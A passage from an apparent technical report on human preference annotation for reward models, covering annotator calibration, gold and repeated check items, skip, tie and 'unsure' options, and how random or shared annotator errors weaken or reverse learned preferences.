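Projects that compare responses can shuffle the order so that the better response appears equally often on the left and right, but annotators can learn other patterns. If the longer response wins in 80% of the calibration items, they may conclude that the researchers like long answers. A project can guard against this by checking how often the longer, the more heavily formatted and the more cautious response wins in its calibration set.

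Early items can also shift the standard that annotators apply later, an effect called threshold priming. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) studied people judging whether documents were relevant to a topic. People who saw poor documents early tended to give later ones higher scores. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) examines the same effect in language models that judge documents in batches, so replacing people with AI judges may not remove the problem.

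Priming has the opposite effect to the assimilation found among people scoring translations, who gave an item a lower score after seeing a poor one. Both could happen at once if a single item moves the next score closer to its own while a long run of items sets expectations. Like leniency, priming should affect choices of the better response less than safety flags or ratings of how much better one response is. For example, annotators who calibrate only on pairs with a glaring difference may later record moderate differences as slight. The first calibration set should therefore contain both close and easy pairs, and both good and bad responses.

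Discussing comparisons is another way to calibrate annotators. In OpenAI's 2020 project, researchers agreed with one another 65% to 80% of the time, depending on how hard the comparisons were, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that gain probably came from noticing missed details, and some from people giving way to a colleague. A project should measure agreement on new items after a discussion, because agreement on the discussed items is weak evidence of how people will judge alone.

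### What calibration predicts in essay scoring

The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, has studied calibration among people who score essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) asked 45 scorers to mark a calibration set of 75 essays and then another 100. Experts had already decided the correct scores.

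Scorers who did better on the calibration set were also more accurate afterwards. The full 75-essay test predicted later accuracy better than a ten-essay test, but the two gave the same pass-or-fail result in 87% of cases, equivalent to about six of the 45 scorers getting a different result. This agreement means less if most scorers passed the long test. If 85% did, passing everyone would match its results 85% of the time.

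Ricker-Pedley also examined a stricter rule that allowed no scores far from the correct one. This rule was more closely linked to later accuracy but classified people much less reliably when the test was short. One bad score in ten may be an accident, so a preference project should be wary of removing someone over a single failed gold item.

The study is encouraging for preference work, but all the essays answered the same question, whereas an annotator may calibrate on recipes and then judge tax advice. Essay scorers also have a detailed scoring guide and settled answers, which many preference questions lack.

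Calibration wears off eventually, but its effect seems to last longer than a day. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied 46 scorers and found that the effect of calibrating on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring. They suggest that daily calibration may be unnecessary.

Time away seems to matter more. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* that the more days GRE scorers had been away, the less accurate they were in live scoring. The gaps were not assigned at random, so people who score rarely may differ in other ways, but forgetting the standard is a natural explanation.

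An annotator who returns after a three-week break may be rested but no longer remember how the project weighs accuracy against tone. Forgetting could also have contributed to the falling agreement among the Setswana students, who spread their last batch of tweets over a month. A short calibration set after each long break would address this and take less time than one every morning.

### What visible gold improves

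Hettiachchi and colleagues tested visible gold on a tedious task in which people on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around every face in photographs with up to 14 faces. The researchers measured accuracy as the area shared by the drawn box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. After a gold photograph, people saw which faces they had missed, which boxes matched no face, and how accurate their other boxes were.

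| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No gold | 73.7% |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5% |
| One task in five is visible gold | 75.5% |
| One in five, with a bonus for good work instead of a warning | 74.7% |
| Frequent gold at first, then one task in 20 | 75.7% |
| Frequent gold at first, plus a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

None of the four other methods they tried raised accuracy. Paying more for photographs with more faces, for example, lowered it to 69.1%.

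The schedule made little difference to average accuracy. But accuracy fell as people completed more tasks if they had no gold or had it only at the start, and held steady if gold continued throughout. Feedback may have discouraged people from doing just enough to get by, which explains this better than reduced fatigue does, because feedback doesn't give anyone a rest. Another possibility is that weaker annotators left. Many people in the visible gold versions quit after a few tasks, and Hettiachchi and colleagues think the quality checks drove some of them away. If so, a better group of people annotated the later photographs, even if no individual improved.

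The cause of the gain in the last row is also unclear. This version showed each person's accuracy in a banner, paid bonuses, issued another gold item after each failure, and could block people who failed three consecutive gold items. Any of these could have helped, and blocking raises the average simply by removing poor work.

*Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* reports a telephone survey of 36 people who scored language tests or GRE essays. They wanted immediate, concise feedback that explained why a score was wrong. A survey can't establish that such feedback makes scorers more accurate, but their preference fits the design of OpenAI's training, in which annotators saw the researchers' reasons straight away.

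Like entry tests, visible gold items are safest for factual errors and written rules. If the "right answer" is a matter of taste, annotators learn from every gold item to adopt the researchers' taste.

### Whether consistent annotators are accurate

Repeated items are attractive because they need no answer key. In *Deja Vu* (2017), Williams, Goh and colleagues tested whether people who give the same answer twice are also more accurate. They recruited 402 people on Mechanical Turk to count either flowers in pictures of dried plants or the Greek letter tau in ancient manuscripts. Each person saw ten pictures, one of which was a repeat. The repeat came after either one or six other pictures, and for half the participants it was a mirror image.

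People who answered repeated items consistently were more accurate at counting flowers, but not at counting taus. One plausible reason is that someone who mistakes another letter for tau will make the same mistake twice. Agreement with the majority predicted accuracy in both tasks, so shared items were a better guide to accuracy than repeats. Each person had only one repeat, so the study could measure individual consistency only very roughly.

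About 90% of people missed the repeats when one picture came in between, and 95% when six did. Those who noticed were generally less consistent, perhaps because they began to doubt their first count. But among people counting taus in pictures that weren't reversed, those who noticed were more consistent, as one would expect if they remembered their first answer. A question about an unusual medical problem may be more memorable than a picture of a plant, so preference projects should leave a longer gap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and a different session where possible. Swapping the order of the two responses would also help disguise the repeat.

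### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100, and some happened to score nearly identical exchanges more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The two responses were identical in 65 of those 136 pairs. In the other 71, they differed at least slightly, so different scores may have been justified.

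The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion, and that in 14 they had formed one on the spot. These judgments are interpretations of the content, since nobody asked the annotators what they were thinking.

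PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, also out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified seven pairs of similar prompts and found 673 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair. In 240 cases (36%), the ratings were at least 15 points apart. This figure overstates the problem, because the prompts in four of the seven pairs weren't equivalent. For instance, the first prompt in one pair asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the second about gaining the trust of teenagers, and the researchers expected a higher rating for the first. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, people correctly rated the worse prompt higher in roughly 106 of the 240 cases.

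The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. In 17% of cases, people rated two versions of the same request more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

For their best-known result, that removing inconsistent annotators changes majority verdicts, the researchers used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

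inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers split annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then simulated majority votes by five people on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by more than 13 points.

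The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency can't account for every flip.

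More seriously, the ratio can penalise careful judgment. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from innocent to appalling. One person rates them 85, 90, 90, 95 and 90, a variance of 10. Another rates them 10, 30, 60, 90 and 100, a variance of 1,176. If random sets of ratings have a variance of 1,200 for both people, their ratios are 0.01 and 0.98. The second person's ratings look almost random, but that person may have distinguished between the prompts. This could partly explain why people with low ratios gave higher harm ratings overall.

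None of these results shows fatigue, because Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare ratings by time worked, and someone with no opinion about a greeting may score it erratically even when rested. The researchers doubt that inattention is the main cause, since the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted it, so a project couldn't screen for it in advance.

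The less consistent half was also more permissive. The strongest objection to filtering is therefore that it removes many of the people who think a given prompt is harmless, some of whom may hold that view sincerely. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that ratings which look incoherent could reflect values the researchers don't understand, and that nobody has shown that filtering on their measures improves a reward model. OpenAI's experience with low-confidence labels is another reason for caution.

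A project has better grounds for excluding an annotator who gives contradictory ratings to identical items than one whose ratings vary across different items on the same theme. Before excluding anyone, it should check whether the remaining annotators' ratings lean in a different direction from the full group's.

### How many check items it takes to notice a decline

Check items can detect gross carelessness quickly, but small declines take a surprisingly large number of them. Suppose an annotator's agreement with the answer key falls from p₁ to p₂. The number of items a project needs both before and after the change is about:

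n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 75% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 items on each side of the comparison.

An annotator who makes 100 comparisons a day, 15% of them check items, completes 15 check items a day.

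| Fall in agreement | Items needed on each side | Working days on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 | 83 |
| 75% to 65% | 325 | 22 |
| 75% to 60% | 149 | 10 |
| 75% to 50% (guessing) | 55 | 4 |

The annotator would have worked at the lower standard for about four months before the project confirmed a five-point fall. Using the same items before and after removes differences in difficulty, but doesn't greatly reduce the number of items needed. If 32% of answers change on a second viewing anyway, as in the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the project still needs about 1,000 repeated items.

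A single bad afternoon is even harder to detect. Suppose an annotator sees seven check items after lunch, and the project investigates whenever they get three or fewer right. An annotator who guesses all afternoon will trigger an investigation half the time, while one working at their usual 75% accuracy will trigger one on 7% of afternoons. If the annotator spends one afternoon in 20 guessing, nearly three-quarters of the investigations will be into afternoons when they were working normally.

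The usual recommendations for check items are far below these numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues advise 15–20 repeated items per person. With 20 repeats and a match rate of 68%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to rank ordinary annotators. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on estimating quantities such as prices: the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a person gives, so someone who gives 400 labels would get 20. That may be enough to decide how much weight to give a person's answers, but not to detect a drop in their accuracy.

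Pooling annotators' results makes small changes in agreement detectable. A project with 100 annotators collects 1,500 check judgments a day, about 750 in each half of the shift. Within two days, it could detect whether the group's agreement is five points lower in the afternoon, provided it uses many different items and randomly assigns them to mornings and afternoons. Check items are therefore much better for testing a rule that applies to everyone, such as a limit on session length, than for monitoring one person's work during a day.

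A project can also monitor individual annotators through data that comes with every label, such as response times and long runs of the same choice. This data builds up much faster than results from 15 check items a day, but it can only help reviewers choose whose work to reread.

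## Skip, tie and "not sure" options

Rest, training and regular checks don't help an annotator who knows nothing about medicine compare two answers about a heart drug. Some projects let the annotator pass the task to someone else, some accept an answer marked as uncertain, and some require a choice.

### Four ways of not picking a clear winner

Projects often merge four actions that mean different things:

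- *Skipping* leaves the task unjudged, because the annotator can't judge it or the rules forbid it.
- *Declaring a tie* is a judgment that the two responses are about equally good.
- *Reporting low confidence* means choosing a response and adding that the choice may be wrong.
- *Rejecting both* is a judgment that neither response is good enough for the comparison to matter.

These actions affect training differently. Suppose a reward model gives response A a 73% chance of being preferred to response B, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example.

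| Annotator's action | What enters the dataset | Effect on the gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A | A label for A | Widens it, with a strength of 0.27 |
| Picks B | A label for B | Narrows it, with a strength of 0.73 |
| Declares a tie | Half a vote for each, or nothing if the project drops ties | Narrows it, with a strength of 0.23, or none |
| Picks A with low confidence | A label for A and a note | Same as picking A, unless training uses the note |
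| Skips | Nothing, unless someone else judges the pair | None |
| Rejects both | Usually nothing | None |

In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted ties as half a vote for each answer. This is reasonable if annotators choose a tie only when they find the answers equally good. But without a skip or "not sure" option, annotators who can't understand two medical answers, for example, will also choose a tie, and training will pull the answers' scores together even if one of them is dangerous.

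Dropping pairs in which both responses were rejected loses the information that both were bad. Comparisons can't record this either, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. To teach a reward model that both responses are bad, a project needs a separate rating for each one.

### Skipping, guessing and passing the prompt on

Annotators who can skip freely have an incentive to avoid long or difficult prompts, especially if they work against a timer or are paid per task. The dataset then has the fewest labels where guidance would help the model most. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, a study of how to pay people for skipping honestly, point out that skipped answers aren't missing at random, because people skip the harder questions. The remaining labels can also mislead. If annotators judge a tax question only when one answer is obviously wrong,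 the reward model is trained on glaring tax errors but no subtle ones.

When a project bans skips, annotators fill these gaps with guesses. Suppose a project has 1,000 prompts, 200 of which need a specialist. Annotators are right 75% of the time on the ordinary prompts. On the specialist prompts, non-specialists are right 55% of the time and specialists 80%. Under the (2p − 1)² rule from the discussion of session caps, where p is accuracy, a specialist's label is worth 0.36 and a non-specialist's 0.01, so one specialist label is worth about as much as 36 non-specialist labels.

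| Rule | Labels | Value of the specialist labels alone | Value of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators skip, and nobody replaces the labels | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Annotators must answer | 1,000 | 2 | 176 |
| Skipped prompts go to specialists | 1,000 | 72 | 270 |

The last column assumes that training gives every label the same weight and that what the model learns from one subject carries over to others. Under those assumptions, forced answers are worse than no answers, because 200 near-guesses dilute the other 800 labels. Passing the prompts to specialists works better than either.

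If a non-specialist's label costs $1, a specialist's is worth up to $36. It may be worth more in practice, because that estimate doesn't account for shared mistakes, such as everyone trusting the more confident answer. Even if mistakes were independent, a majority vote would need about 70 non-specialists to be right 80% of the time on any one prompt.

Skipping also lets annotators label only the prompts they understand. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator as someone who judges some comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. In that model, a non-specialist with 55% accuracy could be someone who judges one prompt in six as well as a specialist does and guesses on the other five. Their labels would be worth 2 if they answered all 200 prompts and 12 if they answered only the 33 they understood, and specialists could then judge the other 167. This requires annotators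 to recognise what they don't know, which is hardest when a wrong answer sounds plausible.

Skips also take time. If annotators read for two minutes before each skip, 200 skips use nearly seven hours. Sorting prompts by subject before annotators see them avoids most of this lost time.

### Google's ban on skipping specialist prompts

In December 2024, Google stopped telling the GlobalLogic contractors who rate Gemini's answers to skip prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen, quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content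 that required special consent forms.

Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously skip. One contractor objected that they had thought skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the prompt to someone better.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and said again that it uses their ratings to measure its systems. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

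Google's reply is partly persuasive, because a person who knows no cardiology can still notice that an answer is rambling or ignores half the question. But the rule works only if Google keeps these judgments separate from judgments of accuracy and uses the notes. If a contractor's opinion of the layout becomes the overall rating of a medical answer, Google will overrate answers that are well presented but wrong. Neither news report establishes how Google used the notes, or whether skipped prompts went to specialists under the old rule. If those prompts were just dropped, the new rule at least produced some information about them.

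### Skips that a project requires

Some projects require annotators to skip certain tasks. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators had to flag and skip any task that contained personal information, such as a name with an address or a phone number. They also had to skip tasks that required coding or fluency in another language, and questions about the assistant's own identity. Software had already filtered out most code and non-English text, so annotators only had to catch what it missed.

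For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's later dataset, Wang and colleagues told general annotators to skip coding tasks and gave a separate set of coding tasks to people with software engineering experience. They gave science tasks to people with relevant degrees and tasks in other languages to fluent speakers. This resembles the third rule in the example above, but the researchers assigned prompts to specialists from the start instead of waiting for others to skip them.

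The project also required annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, even if they had relevant expertise. One example in the guidelines is a person asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. There are good reasons not to ask contractors to judge such answers, but a reward model trained only on this dataset would have almost no labels to learn from on these subjects, so its developer would need another source.

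HelpSteer3-Preference also let annotators mark "Neither response is valid" when both responses were too bad to be worth comparing. Each pair had three to five annotators, and the researchers removed it if even one of them did so. If each annotator independently rejected 5% of acceptable pairs by mistake, this rule would remove 14% of the acceptable pairs with three annotators and 23% of those with five. It would also remove the prompts on which both models failed badly, which are often the ones where a developer most wants to improve. Removing a pair only when a majority rejects it would prevent most of the accidental losses, and keeping the rejected pairs in a separate file would preserve the failures for study.

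### Whether people overuse the way out

WebGPT's annotators could flag a question that didn't make sense or shouldn't be answered, and then skip the rest of the comparison. Towards the end of the project, Nakano and colleagues removed the flags because they felt annotators were overusing them. They don't report how often annotators used the flags or how many flags were wrong.

These annotators earned an hourly wage, so pay doesn't explain the overuse, but skipping spared them a demanding task. Some may also have disagreed with the researchers about which questions made sense. Removing the flags stopped annotators from skipping for either reason, but it also forced them to compare answers to meaningless questions. For a separate evaluation with new annotators, the researchers kept a checkbox for questions that made no sense and asked people to use it sparingly.

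Survey researchers have also long debated whether to offer a "don't know" option. The classic argument for it is that people otherwise make up an answer. In a 1980 study by George Bishop and colleagues, about a third of people gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Critics reply that people also choose the option when they have an opinion but don't want to think about it. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments that compared questions with and without a "no opinion" option. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, put in little effort, or were asked the question late in the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time, so the people who would otherwise have chosen it seem to have had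 real opinions.

The two findings apply to different kinds of preference question. Most people have some view on which of two birthday poems is nicer, so annotators may use a skip option there mainly to save effort. But few people have a useful view on which of two proofs is correct, and forcing them to choose produces answers like those about the invented law. The finding about late questions also suggests a check for tiredness. If annotators see prompts in random order and skip more of them in the last hour of a shift, the prompts can't be the reason.

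### Paying people to skip honestly

Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule under which annotators earn the most by skipping exactly when they are unsure. The project hides a few gold items among the ordinary ones and sets a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which it wants an answer. The payment starts small. Each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1/T, each skipped gold item leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong gold answer cuts it to zero:

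payment = maximum × T^G × (1/T)^C if no gold answer is wrong, and zero otherwise

Here G is the number of gold items and C is the number the annotator answers correctly. With three gold items, a threshold of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

An annotator who thinks an answer has probability p of being right can expect it to multiply the payment by:

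p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Skipping leaves the payment unchanged, so answering pays better than skipping when p is above T and worse when p is below it. Annotators don't know which items are gold, so the same reasoning applies to every item.

Simpler schemes can also reward honest skipping. In the same example, a project could pay 26.7 cents for each correct gold answer, half that for a skip and nothing for a mistake. But someone who guessed on every two-option item would then earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under the doubling rule. Shah and Zhou prove that the doubling rule is the only one that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to anyone who answers every gold item they attempt incorrectly.

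Preference labels need a threshold above one half. With only two options, an annotator who guesses is right half the time, so at a threshold of one half skipping would never pay better than guessing. A natural choice is the accuracy below which extra labels add more noise than signal, which is 62.5% if the other labels are 75% accurate. The payment then starts at 19.5 cents and rises by 60% with each correct gold answer, up to the maximum of 80 cents. Non-specialists who are right 55% of the time would expect only 13 cents from answering all three gold items, so they would earn more by skipping them.

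The rule is harsh on good annotators, though. Someone who is right 80% of the time would earn an average of 41 cents per batch but would get nothing in almost half of all batches. With ten gold items, they would get nothing 89% of the time. Shah and Zhou limit their rule to questions with one correct answer, so, like other uses of gold items, it is better suited to checking facts or code than to judging tone. It should only determine a bonus on top of fixed pay, as it did in Shah and Zhou's experiments.

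They tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, ranging from labelling images to recognising speech. For each task, 35 people earned a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip, 35 worked under the skipping rule, and 35 worked under a version with several confidence levels. Under both new rules, people made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost. Answers given with higher confidence were also more often correct.

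Some of that improvement is automatic, because people who skip leave out their weakest answers. A fairer test is whether the combined answers improve even though there are fewer of them. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew random groups of 3 to 11 people and took a majority vote. The skipping rule produced fewer errors in most cases and at least halved them in many.

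The experiments changed the options and the pay at the same time, so an "I'm not sure" button without the pay change might have worked just as well. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary. They expect people to try to game a payment rule only when a platform uses it for a long time or the stakes are higher, and short experiments can't test that.

### Whether to keep labels that annotators doubt

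Annotators can also give an answer and mark it as unsure. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project kept such labels for training, although they helped its reward model less than confident ones did. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, researchers instead manually reviewed every annotation marked "unsure" and dropped it after confirmation.

Both policies can be right, because "unsure" labels vary widely in accuracy. Against the 62.5% threshold, hesitant labels still help if they are right 65% of the time but do harm if they are right 55% of the time. Low confidence on OpenAI's nine-point scale could mean a slight but real preference, while a separate "unsure" box may attract more outright guesses. A project can check how accurate its doubtful labels are by comparing a sample of them with the judgments of researchers or specialists.

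Training can average out many labeling mistakes, but a wrong label in a test set counts against a model that gave the right answer. OpenAI therefore had good reason to exclude doubtful labels when it chose between reward models.

A project that records annotators' confidence can give uncertain labels less weight instead of dropping them or counting them fully. In the example with 1,000 prompts, counting the 200 near-guesses at full weight lowers the dataset's value from 200 to 176. Giving each of them a fifth of the normal weight raises the value slightly, from 200 to 202.

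Some unsure annotators only need help to decide. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators submitted their own judgment, then saw an AI-generated comparison of the information in each response and could revise their answer. The comparison can help tired annotators notice details they missed. It could also draw them towards the AI's view, so a project should keep both answers and check how often and in which direction people change them.

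### What ties mean in preference data

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines usually exclude ties explicitly. The apparent reason, given in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), is that a pair with no preferred response seems to contain no useful information.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show that forcing a choice has a cost. They assume that annotators who see a tie pick a response at random. Random picks make the better response look less superior than it is, so the reward model learns too small a gap between the two scores:

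learned gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

Here d is the true gap, and θ, which is at least 1, sets how readily people call a tie. If people call two equally good responses a tie one-third of the time, θ is 2, and the reward model learns a true gap of 1 as 0.90. If they do so half the time, θ is 3, and the model learns the same gap as 0.77.

By this formula, small gaps shrink by a fraction equal to the square of the tie rate for equally good responses. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a rough idea of that rate. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, it found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. At 21%, small gaps would shrink by only about 4%. Shrinking every gap by a similar proportion also leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so this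 bias seems minor. Liu and colleagues found that training with ties produced better models, but AI models had supplied the tie labels because too few human ones were available.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher rate in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, with draws making up 30–40% of votes in three datasets from the same website. The site has offered separate buttons for a tie and for two bad answers, so part of the difference may come from counting both as draws.

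Tang and colleagues also question whether a draw is evidence that two models are equally able. The usual rating systems treat it as such and move the models' ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions than on others, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Two models that can both name the capital of France may differ greatly on harder questions.

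This is a good reason to be careful with ties when ranking models, but not when training a reward model. A reward model scores individual responses, and two correct answers about the capital of France should get similar scores, so half a vote for each is the right label even if one model is better on other prompts.

Projects have to distinguish ties from disagreements. If half the annotators strongly prefer a blunt answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the average preference is zero, just as it is when everyone finds the answers equal. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models favour one response about as decisively when annotators disagree as when they agree. A project that stores each annotator's answer, and not just the average, can treat ties and disagreements differently.

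HelpSteer3-Preference had no tie option, and Wang and colleagues told annotators who considered two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. This breaks the assumption of random picks, so forced choices consistently favour brevity as well as shrinking the gap. When all three annotators see a tie and follow the rule, the pair enters training as a slight preference for the shorter response. When they have real but slight preferences that conflict, the average rounds to zero and the researchers leave the pair out of training. The rule may offset annotators' usual liking for length, but without a tie option nobody can tell how many of the slight preferences for shorter responses are genuine.

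## How errors from tired or hurried annotators reach the trained model

When tired or hurried annotators make random mistakes, the model learns the right preferences too weakly. If they take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer response, the model can learn the wrong preferences.

### Random mistakes weaken a preference

Suppose annotators record the opposite of their real choice with probability ε, whichever response is better. If the true gap between the two scores is Δr, the share of labels that favour the better response is:

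observed preference = (1 − ε)σ(Δr) + ε(1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δr)

If the true reward gap between two responses is 2, annotators who make no errors prefer the better one 88% of the time (σ(Δr)). If 10% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.1), only 80% favour the better response, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.4. Annotators who choose at random on a fifth of pairs have the same effect, because half of their random choices match the label they would have given anyway.

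| True gap | Learned gap, 10% of labels wrong | Learned gap, 30% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |

The better response still gets the higher score as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but the errors shrink the gap between the scores, most of all when the preference is strong. With 10% of labels wrong, the learned gap can't exceed log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so a dangerous answer may score only a little lower than a merely poor one.

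More labels of the same quality make the estimate steadier, but it still settles at 1.4 instead of 2. Majority votes lower the error rate of the labels. If three annotators each have an independent 10% chance of mislabeling a pair with a clear right answer, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Real error rates probably vary from pair to pair, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance of a flipped label from features of each pair. If annotators mislabel 5% of pairs of short answers and 30% of pairs of long ones, the reward model learns a true reward gap of 2 between two answers as 1.7 for short answers and 0.6 for long ones. It would still rank the answers in both kinds of pair correctly, but training would reward the chatbot less for improving its long answers.

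### A shared shortcut can reverse a preference

Now suppose that annotators judge carefully except in a share q of cases, where they simply pick the longer response. If careful annotators choose the longer response with probability p, then:

chance of choosing the longer response = (1 − q)p + q

If the shorter response in a pair is better and careful annotators choose it 60% of the time, p is 0.4. With q = 0.2, annotators choose the longer response 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the worse response higher.

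At q = 0.2, this reversal affects every pair in which careful annotators choose the shorter response between 50% and 62.5% of the time. A project most needs careful judgment on close comparisons like these.

The table shows how often the better, shorter response wins if annotators are careless in 20% of their judgments.

| Who decides | No carelessness | Careless annotators toss a coin | Careless annotators pick the longer response |
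|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 60% | 58% | 48% |
| Majority of 3 | 65% | 62% | 47% |
| Majority of 101 | 98% | 95% | 34% |

Voting magnifies whichever choice a single annotator is more likely to make. If annotators share a shortcut that usually leads to the wrong answer, collecting more labels makes that answer more likely to win and seem more certain. Voting would still help if annotators used different shortcuts, because some of their mistakes would cancel out.

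Training the chatbot can then magnify a small bias. When two responses are equally good, these annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time, which gives it a bonus of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in the reward model's scores. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for departing from its original behaviour, and β sets the strength of that penalty. In theory, the best chatbot under this penalty has its original odds of giving the longer response multiplied by e^(0.405/β), which is about 2.3 for β = 0.5 and 58 for β = 0.1. Random mistakes have the opposite effect, because they shrink the gaps between reward scores and so training changes the chatbot less.

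### Experiments that add wrong labels

Researchers can test how much errors matter by corrupting some labels on purpose and training models on the result. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. They trained two small models on each and had GPT-5 compare the results with the models' output before preference training. These are the average win rates over the four combinations:

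| Labels reversed | Direct preference optimization | Ordinary reward model | Reward model corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 76.0% |
| 40% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 70.0% |

For the two reward models, the win rate shows how good a response each picked out of 20 candidates.

Reversing labels in a real dataset raises the error rate by less than the percentage reversed, because some of the labels were already wrong and reversing them corrects them. If 25% were wrong at the start, reversing a random 40% raises the error rate to 45%, an increase of 20 points. Each additional point of real error therefore does about twice as much harm as it appears to in the table.

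Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced labels from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset with random ones, which they compare to the work of annotators who are tired, confused or inattentive. The labels had seven levels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, so about 43% of the random replacements would favour the wrong response. RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, gave these results:

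| Labels replaced | Labels newly favouring the wrong response | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

The researchers also tested "systematic shift noise", which hardly lowered the scores. This doesn't show that shared biases are harmless, because the noise moved each affected label one level up or down with equal probability. It therefore had no overall direction, and it never reversed which response was preferred. The model scored 80.8% with three-quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted. This gap suggests that scores can vary by several points by chance, so the four-point drop from replacing 25% of labels at random could be partly luck.

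*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random errors with a consistent bias by training a small model on Anthropic's 2022 preference data, with labels flipped either at random or to favour shorter responses. The table shows how often the trained models favoured the preferred response in test pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Dr. DPO is a version of direct preference optimization designed to withstand noisy labels.

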